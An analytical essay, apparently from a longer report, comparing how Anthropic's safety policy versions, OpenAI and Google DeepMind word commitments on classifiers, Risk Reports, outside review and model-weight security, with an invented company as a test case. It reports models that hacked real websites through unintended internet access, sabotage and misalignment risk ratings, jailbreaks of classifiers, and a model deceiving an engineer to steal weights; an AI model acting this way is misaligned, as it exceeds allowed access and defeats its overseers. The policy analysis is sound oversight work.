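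Anthropic adds that "specifics may change", but that it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". This lets the company replace one safeguard with another of similar strength, but leaves open how far it could weaken its safeguards after improving them. If its 2027 classifiers were twice as good as the originals, it could return to the originals and still be as robust as it was at the start, though it would break a promise that its measures would never become less robust over time.

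Anthropic weakens the column further in a footnote, which says that readers should treat it as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans". For models that could automate AI research, for example, the column describes Risk Reports as "subject to external review", with no exception. Later in the policy, Anthropic makes that review compulsory only if it has also heavily redacted the public report, and the footnote means that this narrower rule applies.

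The rest of the policy contains no such rule for the classifiers. The nearest equivalent is in the Roadmap, where Anthropic "plans" to maintain protections whose key elements include "safeguards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The word "safeguards" is broader than "classifier guards" and could include refusal training. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the Roadmap. An outsider who wanted to hold Anthropic to keeping its classifiers would therefore have to rely on a summary in one document and a plan in another.

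### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's staff must describe the safeguards for each model the report covers and discuss how effective they are. They then assess the absolute risk that remains for each threat, whether any model has crossed a threshold in the table, and, where relevant, whether Anthropic is meeting the industry recommendation. The report also covers internal models if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, so the policy is broader than the 2024 deployment standard, which was mainly about what customers could do.

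In the last step, Anthropic determines whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 of its policy sets no maximum level of risk, so a large enough benefit can justify a larger risk. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" before training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm. It never put a number on "acceptable", but a model's usefulness could not justify exceeding that level.

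If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal risk is low.

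After an internal review, the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on "the adequacy of the risk assessment" and on any resulting plans. In 2024 the same two officials had to decide whether the safeguards met a standard. An assessment can be adequate because it is careful and honest, even if it concludes that the safeguards are poor.

A Safeguards Report came before the release of a model that needed ASL-3 protections, whereas a Risk Report may come months after a model's release. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but it has no comparable obligation for a model that is equally capable and less well protected. Since version 3.4, the report also has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not guarantee complete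 information about anything after that date.

### Matching the description or reporting the difference

If a Risk Report describes a safeguard as in place or coming shortly, Anthropic will keep its practice in line with that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. The company should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

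Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in March stating that classifiers check all traffic from a business product, then switches them off for that product in April because they are too slow. It can follow the reporting rule by disclosing the change in September. If the change is temporary, the company does not even have to make a "strong attempt" to avoid a significant increase in risk, and the policy sets no maximum length for a temporary change. Version 2.0 required an interim measure to give the same level of assurance as the one it replaced.

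The rule does constrain Anthropic to some extent. The company has to describe its safeguards in enough detail for people to compare one report with the next, and dropping a safeguard without disclosing it would break the policy. But Anthropic can only report deviations it knows about.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, and they depend on Anthropic's competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. There are two situations in which it will delay development and deployment as needed:

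- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell.

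In a third situation, a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

These conditions leave a wide gap. If three companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, Anthropic is neither alone in the lead nor facing only careful competitors, so it has promised no delay. In 2024 an inconclusive case counted against release, but under Appendix A Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

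A model could also be dangerous without being highly capable in this sense. If it could teach novices to make a biological weapon but could not automate AI research, neither promise to delay would apply, even if its classifiers had failed every test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since version 3.0 did not prevent it from pausing.

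### External review

Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that Anthropic has removed so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge whether the report's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic would therefore not have to arrange a review if it published a full report, even on its most dangerous model.

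Reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous abilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, after the executives have approved it. They have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its redactions and any conclusions they reject. Anthropic wants to work toward finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and calls the practice an experiment.

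Version 3.2 gave the Trust two powers in April. The Trust can now request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the model's abilities, though the review may be private. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where before it only had to consult the Trust. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, so no single outside reviewer has to see all of it. In October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of December 15 to publish a proposal on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says it has committed to hosting such evaluators.

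Whether a compulsory review ever happens depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed twice. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 required either that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had probably helped to double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without it. Version 3.4 requires that progress also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much.

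For example, assume that AI ability would rise by 6 points a year without AI's help and that the fastest earlier rate was 10 points. A rate of 13 with AI's help would be more than double 6 and could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1, but under version 3.4 the rate would have to reach 20. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate of progress suggests the trend will continue rather than accelerate. That is a sensible reason for a threshold about acceleration, but the change also postpones the compulsory review and the promises to delay in Appendix A.

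### The February report and its reviewers

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and gave the same rating to sabotage by its own models. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

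The finding on known weapons depended heavily on safeguards, because Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. The company listed its classifiers, its bug bounty, its manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and its searches for widely available universal jailbreaks. It separately assessed Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably less capable and had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections.

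METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy did not require a review. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and published its review in March (METR, 2026). Anthropic then sent METR a revised text, which METR also reviewed.

METR's next review was less favorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) examined the February Risk Report's section on automated research, which took up about five of the report's more than one hundred pages. Anthropic again planned changes to its text during the review. METR still wrote in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026): "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

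METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself might still have been very low. An unconvincing Safeguards Report would have restricted a release under version 2.0, but METR's verdict had no such consequence under version 3.0. Neither review covered the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

### Eleven months without classifiers

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, on August 14, that its blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025, when it introduced the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

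A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company could not find the problem through its usual reviews. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without checks that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message the contractors sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that there was no obvious misuse, provided the screening model flagged the right conversations.

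Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk. It still changed its February rating for known weapons from very low to low, because it had not considered these platforms at the time and now thinks there may be "other, similar issues unknown to us". In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

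The stricter wording of the earlier policy did not prevent the gap. Version 2.2, in force for about nine of the eleven months, required Anthropic to show that other controls made up for any reduction in safeguards for trusted users. The company could hardly have shown this for contractors its vendors had barely checked. The new policy did not help Anthropic find the gap before its first Risk Report either, but the public learned of it from the second report.

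Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (formerly the sabotage category) from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public ones. The Next Web added that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating because models had reached the ceiling of its best tests.

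The analysis of misalignment is also a good example of how safeguards enter a finding about risk. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the risk into types and breaks each type into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Safeguards mostly affect the last factor. If the chance of a catastrophic kind of misalignment were 1 in 1,000, monitoring that stopped half the harm would leave the equivalent of 1 in 2,000, and monitoring that stopped 90 percent would leave 1 in 10,000. Decision-makers could rate either risk as low. A finding of low risk can therefore depend mainly on the belief that the model is well behaved, and readers may learn little from it about how well the monitoring works.

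Mowshowitz accepted the rating of low but doubted some of the reasoning, including Anthropic's argument that a model with dangerous goals would have to think about them at length and that monitoring would catch it at least once. He pointed to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

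### Moving the threshold

Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons between its two reports. Until May, the table covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts such a project needs. The new wording includes somewhat smaller catastrophes, comparable to COVID-19, but requires much more help from the model.

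According to The Next Web, Anthropic found in August that its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Given that finding, it would have been hard to deny that the models met the threshold as previously worded, and Anthropic's plan in that case was to extend its protections to more kinds of use. The October version of the Roadmap still had the old wording, in a part dated February. The policy's table only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so it is unclear which trigger applies.

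Mowshowitz worried that the new threshold leaves out other ways a model could help. He also wrote that he now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally". He expects the company to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous but falls short of one. He thought Anthropic's recent release decisions had been good given the information available, but wanted it to honor its thresholds even when doing so seemed unnecessary.

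### Honesty and self-reporting

Soon after version 3.0 appeared, GovAI wrote that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It valued the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". It hoped that other developers would adopt similar reports, but feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. It thought the update's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how competitors reacted.

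The August report supports both GovAI's praise and its reservation. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Risk Reports, but he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. The contractor gap is the clearest example, but outsiders learned about it only after Anthropic's staff had found it, investigated it and decided how much it mattered.

Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reported that this took 24 minutes and that Anthropic published the model's criticisms and called them fair. One was that part of the report was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was unusually informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published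 the report without revising it to address these points.

An outside reviewer could have challenged the redaction more forcefully. The Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not done so by the time the August report came out. Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least request a review of the next report.

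## How the test for security safeguards changed

Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include security safeguards to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. It has rewritten the test for these safeguards several times since 2023, including once eight days before it first put ASL-3 into effect. Even the strictest wording would have been hard to check, because nobody can directly observe whether a company's weights are safe.

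### Why theft is harder to test than misuse

A red-teamer who gets past a chatbot's safeguards has a transcript that other specialists can check, but the theft of a file can go unnoticed because copying it leaves the original in place. A company that has seen no theft may therefore have had no attackers, stopped them all, or missed one who succeeded.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone steals a company's model weights, and the company would notice half of all thefts. After a year with no alarm, the chance that a theft happened is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 percent. If the company would notice only one theft in ten, it is more likely to have a year with no alarm, but the chance that a theft happened in such a year is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9 percent, barely below the original 10 percent.

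The closest equivalent to red-teaming is a penetration test, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems. A successful break-in shows that a way in exists, but the company learns less if the testers fail. Testers usually have a few weeks and have to obey the law, while a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee and wait for years. An audit checks only whether the controls a company describes exist and work as described.

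A developer could still write a security test that requires a specific result. For example, it could store a dummy file the size of its model weights, give testers three months to steal it, and promise to stop training if they succeeded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worded their tests differently.

### Controls, attackers and levels

A security test can take three forms:

- A list of controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. An auditor can check this, but a thief may find a route that the list does not cover.
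- A class of attacker, such as criminal gangs, who should be unlikely to succeed. This describes the outcome that matters, but someone has to infer it from indirect evidence.
- A level on an external scale. The company cannot redefine the level when it becomes inconvenient, although it can choose a lower one.

The best-known scale comes from RAND, a US research organization. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, each based on the attackers a system should probably be able to stop, and suggests measures for reaching each level.

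| RAND level | Attackers to be stopped | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
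| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND does not certify companies, so a developer that claims a level has to grade itself or hire someone to do it.

### From "unlikely to steal" to "most attackers"

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy specified both a class of attacker and a list of controls. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would harden its security so that non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not do so "without significant expense". The non-state category included hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

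Anthropic based the appendix containing the list on a draft of the RAND report. Staff would reach the weights through managed interfaces and could not download them directly. Anthropic would limit the number of queries for each set of credentials, search its premises for signs of intrusion, and give a dedicated red team continuing access to its designs and code. Anthropic called the items "security themes", and some were too loose to audit. For example, penetration testing was one of several things that "should contribute", with no stated frequency or result.

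Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once the RAND report was out. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that RAND had published the report in May 2024 and the list had never appeared. Stein-Perlman welcomed the detailed account of planned security controls that Anthropic published that October, but Anthropic described the plans as "non-binding".

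In version 2.0, Anthropic asked whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The document's summary referred only to "non-state attackers", but the main text also covered state-sponsored programs that attack many targets at once. The table shows which attackers the test covered and how this changed in May 2025.

| Attacker | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
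|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | In scope | In scope |
| States attacking many targets at once | Significant expense | In scope | In scope |
| States targeting Anthropic | Significant expense | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Employees with access to systems that process the weights | Controls listed, but no stated result | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and compromised by a state | Out of scope |
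| Other employees | Controls listed, but no stated result | In scope | In scope |

The most important promise that version 2.0 dropped was to make theft expensive for every state. Anthropic justified excluding states that targeted the company by saying that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible if the state already has a chemical weapons program, but less plausible if the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic expected to need a higher security standard for that capability threshold.

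To pass, Anthropic had to identify the likely threats, align with recognized security frameworks "where appropriate", develop plans for audits and document how partner companies would meet the same criteria. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post called the frameworks "a grab bag" because Anthropic listed SOC 2, a common type of business audit, beside NIST 800-53, a much more demanding US government catalogue of controls.

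The most precise figure in the standard was for staffing. Anthropic expected to need about 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work. An auditor could check this easily, but Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had already reported a share of around 8 percent in May 2024, so the figure described what the company was already doing. A company could also meet it and still leave its model weights exposed.

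Anthropic expected more testing than it committed to. It expected independent experts to validate its threat analysis, auditors to check a sample of its controls, and "industry-renowned" red-teamers to test its systems periodically. But the criterion only required Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits and for sharing the findings with management, and it set no pass mark for the red-team tests.

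Failing to meet the standard still had severe consequences. If Anthropic could not meet it for a model, it had to pause training any model at least as capable. It could use an interim measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, but if none was adequate, it would delete the weights. Deletion is much more drastic than withdrawing a product, which a company can put back on sale later.

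### The insider footnote

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the insider risk it promised to mitigate. In version 2.0, it had promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

The new definition of "sophisticated" covered any insider, regardless of skill, who had persistent access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. An ordinary engineer acting alone, with no foreign government involved, would be out of scope if the job came with such access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers to be stopped, but the footnote now excluded those best placed to steal the weights. The definitions also overlapped, so an employee who could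 request access but had not yet done so was a basic risk under one sentence and a sophisticated risk under the next.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirement. He argued that safety policies are not supposed to work this way. Anthropic did disclose the change in the policy's changelog and on its public page of updates, but that page called it "a minor revision", which understates a change concerning the group with the easiest access to the weights.

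The changelog gives a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate entry-level AI research, it was mainly worried about the models sabotaging its work, which does not require theft.

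The argument about weapons is incomplete because one theft can be enough, even if there are few potential thieves. Whoever has the weights can copy them or post them online, and Anthropic cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. Its reasoning is stronger if most insider thieves would steal for money or for a competitor, since they would then have little reason to publish the weights. Taken further, the argument would also count against protecting the weights from criminal gangs, which Anthropic continued to do.

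The argument about AI research is better, but it changes Anthropic's position. In 2024, Anthropic expected that threshold to require protection against states. It later split the threshold in two, and version 2.2's explanation applies only to the lower of the two. A model that could replace a junior researcher would still be worth stealing, especially for a company or government behind in AI.

### Would Anthropic have passed the earlier test?

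Public evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic's security would have met the standard in force until May 14. The company explained why it thought protection against these insiders was unnecessary, but did not say whether it already had that protection.

Some of Anthropic's controls would have helped against employees as well as outside hackers. Its announcement of ASL-3 described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. Anthropic had also begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that stored them. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it would take about 93 days, giving the security team far longer to notice.

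Whether Anthropic passed also depends on what "most insider risk" meant. If it meant most insiders, Anthropic probably passed, because most of its employees presumably had no access to these systems. If it meant most of the danger, Anthropic would have had to guard against the people with access, who could do the most damage. The second reading is more natural, and the new footnote made it irrelevant.

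The timing suggests that Anthropic either could not make the earlier case or did not want to, although it may have found the old footnote unclear when applying it. Because version 2.0 put the burden of proof on the company, outsiders have no grounds for saying that Anthropic would have passed, though they cannot show that it would have failed.

### Opportunistic thieves and RAND's fourth level

Version 3.0 has no separate security standard. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its recommendation to the industry will probably require "precautions against opportunistic theft", such as central control over software updates and third-party applications.

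In versions 2.0 and 2.2, "opportunistic" described the attackers that the lower standard, ASL-2, should mostly stop, while ASL-3 also covered organized criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is therefore close to what it once required for its less dangerous models. Its own ASL-3 protections include "a number of noteworthy security controls", but the policy does not name them and no longer lists the attackers they have to stop.

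The recommendations for more dangerous models are much stricter. If a model could help produce novel weapons or automate AI research, Anthropic thinks adequate protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". The level could vary with the strongest likely attackers. Developers and states that had joined a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats. GovAI used a RAND security level as an example of a measure affected by Anthropic's collective-action argument.

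For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access". Developers would need controls that apply even to the chief executive and the engineers with the most access. This is far stronger than the protection Anthropic stopped promising in May 2025, but it is a recommendation rather than a promise.

Anthropic's own plan for that threshold consists of research and monitoring. It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees. The plan also includes "moonshot" projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, which Anthropic had launched by April 2026, according to its log of updates. These projects could improve security more than any rule on a list, but Anthropic can complete them without reaching SL4. Anthropic kept the wording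 on opportunistic theft and SL4 in version 3.4.

The policy now also covers theft by the models themselves. Stein-Perlman had noticed that version 1.0 used the word "containment", which could cover a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while version 2.0 referred only to "security". Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own AI systems. An excluded insider could be a serious problem here too, because a model could persuade or deceive an engineer with access and then use that person's permissions.

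### OpenAI's list and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI replaced a general aim with a list of measures. In its 2023 trial framework, it promised to harden its security by the time a model's risk before mitigation reached "high", using controls designed to help prevent theft. Its security team would choose the controls, which might include restricting access to a named group of people, but OpenAI did not commit to any particular measure.

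The April 2025 framework lists practices that OpenAI will require for High models, including analyzing threats, building several layers of defense, giving employees only the access their jobs require, securing the software supply chain and monitoring for intruders. OpenAI also requires regular audits by independent firms. But the list is organized by practice, so a reader cannot tell whether a High model should be safe from a criminal gang, a dishonest engineer or a foreign state.

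Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described five levels of security controls, from normal industry practice to systems that would keep the weights out of reach of almost all staff. As with its deployment levels, it did not assign them to particular thresholds. Version 2.0 replaced these levels with RAND's and recommended one for each threshold. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 and SL4 for the AI research thresholds. Version 3.0 kept this approach.

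For biological weapons, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now recommend roughly the same level of security to the industry, since Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which is RAND's level for defending against opportunistic professionals. It is easier to check whether a developer meets Google DeepMind's version, because RAND has published measures for each level. It is still a recommendation, and Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones.

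### When a failed test would breach the policy

Norland, the invented company with the nerve agent model, now hires a team to test its security. One tester poses as an engineer who can request temporary access to the weights, and gets a dummy copy out of the building. This would be strong evidence under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy that Norland had not dealt with most insider risk, but it would not count under version 2.2, because that engineer is out of scope. A break-in from outside using a criminal gang's methods would count against Norland under both versions.

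Even then, the break-in alone would not breach the policy. Norland's executives would have to decide whether they could still argue that the company was highly protected, perhaps because staff had fixed the flaw the next day. Norland would breach the policy if its executives could no longer argue this and it kept training without an adequate interim measure. The table separates this kind of result from an audit that finds a control missing.

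| Policy | Would a successful break-in by testers breach it? | Would a missing control breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Not by itself, but it could show that theft was not "unlikely" | Yes, if the item in the appendix was definite enough |
| Anthropic 2.0 and 2.2 | Only if the company could no longer make its case and did not act | Only on the same condition |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 | No | Only if protections became weaker than promised, or Anthropic did not report a noteworthy change |
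| OpenAI 2023 | No | No, since the specific controls were optional |
| OpenAI 2025 | No | Yes, if the practice is on the required list |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | No | No, since the levels were illustrative |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.0 | No | No, since the levels are recommendations |

Of these tests, OpenAI's current list is the one whose breach an auditor could most easily prove. Skipping the independent audits would plainly break the promise. But a company could complete every item, lose its weights to a patient attacker and still be in compliance. Anthropic's 2024 wording addressed theft more directly, but it let executives decide what a break-in meant, and its audit plans provided for sharing the findings with management, not with the public.

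## Whether a named safeguard still has to work

A developer can leave a safeguard running exactly as its policy describes while attackers get steadily better at beating it. Whether the developer has then broken its word depends on what it promised. It can promise any of three things about a safeguard it names:

- Presence: the safeguard is in place. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to run classifiers or similar tools on an ASL-3 model, but it did not say how much misuse they had to catch.
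- Performance: the safeguard reaches a stated level. xAI's old limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries was a promise of this kind, and so is Anthropic's current promise about classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones.
- Contribution: the safeguard does enough, alongside other measures, to make the whole system safe enough. Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's version 2 both mostly work this way.

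Suppose a classifier blocks 99 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests, and staff who read conversations later notice half of the rest. Ten requests get through and five go unnoticed. The company then loosens the classifier so that it blocks 95 percent, and hires enough staff to notice 90 percent of the rest. Now 50 requests get through and five go unnoticed. This change would keep a promise to run a classifier but break a promise that it will block 98 percent of dangerous requests. It is harder to judge whether the change would break a promise about what the classifier contributes, because the number of unnoticed requests stays the same, but 50 requests instead of ten are answered before anyone can act.

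A stated level is useful only if it measures something that matters. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic counted its security staffing commitment as fulfilled with 5.2 percent of its employees working on security, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. That share is weak evidence of whether someone could steal the model's weights.

### One case under five policies

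Norland, the invented company, now has a model past the biological weapons threshold. A classifier blocks dangerous requests and answers as they occur, and staff read a sample of conversations afterwards. The system passed Norland's tests before launch. Some weeks later, outside testers find a universal jailbreak after 40 hours of work and report it. Norland patches it in five days and finds no sign that anyone else used it. An attacker would need the model's help over about 60 days to cause a catastrophe.

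Under Anthropic's version 1.0, Norland has kept its promise. Anthropic's example of patching promptly was to take half the time in which the harm could realistically occur, which here is 30 days. Finding the jailbreak after launch does not invalidate the launch, because the expert red-teaming test was a condition for deploying the model. If the testers had found the same jailbreak the day before launch, and it gave significant help with a weapon, Norland would have had to fix it and show that the experts could no longer get such help before releasing the model.

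Under version 2.0, Norland has to show that it fixed the problem quickly enough to keep the overall system from "meaningfully increasing" an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Five days out of 60 suggests that it did, since an attacker would have lost the model's help with most of the work still to do. But if an attacker could collect all the instructions they needed in one weekend and work from them alone, five days would be too slow. Norland's executives would have to decide which case is more realistic.

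Under version 3.0, the discovery of the jailbreak is not a breach. One jailbreak does not show that Norland's classifier is weaker than the first classifiers, and Anthropic set no deadline for patches.

OpenAI's trial framework was stricter as written. It allowed deployment only if a model scored "medium" or below with its mitigations in place, and it based the score on the worst known case. For five days, Norland's worst known case includes a jailbreak that gives novices serious help, which is roughly how OpenAI defined high risk. Read literally, the framework puts the model over the limit until the patch arrives. But OpenAI did not specify how soon a new discovery had to change the score, or whether a company had to withdraw a model already on sale.

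Under version 2, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are "not working as expected". Norland would keep this promise by carrying out the review. It could even argue that it had expected an occasional jailbreak and that the safeguards were therefore working as expected.

### Three changes to the case

In the first variation, Norland loosens the classifier, which has been blocking harmless questions from biology students, and hires more staff to read conversations. As in the earlier example, the blocking rate falls from 99 to 95 percent. Version 1.0 has no minimum blocking rate, so the result depends on whether experts would still fail against the loosened system. Anthropic did not specify whether a change in safeguards required a new test. Version 2.0 lets one layer make up for another if the whole remains robust. The classifier clause in version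 3.0 would make this a breach if the classifier had become weaker than the first classifiers, but Anthropic also wrote that specifics may change as long as its measures remain equally robust overall.

OpenAI's trial framework would call for a new score. The extra staff might not improve it, because evaluating the model's answers does not measure how quickly someone reads them. Under version 2, a significant change in how a company deploys a model brings the model back under the framework if the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. Norland would then have to write a new report, in which it could rely more on monitoring.

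In the second variation, forty business customers complain that the classifier slows their products down. Norland confirms that the companies exist and switches the classifier off for them, leaving no automated check. This breaches version 1.0, which allowed access without the usual safeguards only for vetted users whose legitimate work could not be separated from the dangerous ability, whereas these customers only want faster answers. Keeping the arrangement would also breach version 2.0, because confirming that a company exists does not provide "equivalent levels of assurance".

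The other three policies give developers more leeway. Version 3.0 anticipates exemptions for trusted users and lets the company report a change later, though the company should try hard to keep a lasting change from significantly increasing the risk. The trial framework gives the model one score and does not explain how that score should account for a small group of customers with fewer safeguards. Under OpenAI's version 2, Norland could claim that the forty companies are trustworthy, and Norland's leadership would have to decide whether an identity check supports that claim.

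In the last variation, the patch takes 45 days. That is 50% longer than version 1.0's example deadline of 30 days, and an attacker would have had the model's help for three-quarters of the project. Norland could argue that the deadline was only an example of promptness, but it would have to explain why 45 days was prompt. Under version 2.0, Norland would struggle to show that the delay had not helped an attacker, and it would need an interim measure, such as blocking all answers about the subject. Version 3.0 sets no deadline, so Norland would still not have missed one.

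| Case | Anthropic 1.0 | Anthropic 2.0 | Anthropic 3.0 | OpenAI beta | OpenAI version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak patched in 5 days | No breach | Judgment | No breach | Judgment | No breach, if Norland reviews its safeguards |
| Weaker classifier, better monitoring | Judgment | Judgment | Judgment | Judgment | Judgment |
| Classifier off for forty customers | Breach | Breach | Judgment | Judgment | Judgment |
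| Patch takes 45 days | Breach, if the example deadline binds | Judgment | No breach | Judgment | Judgment |

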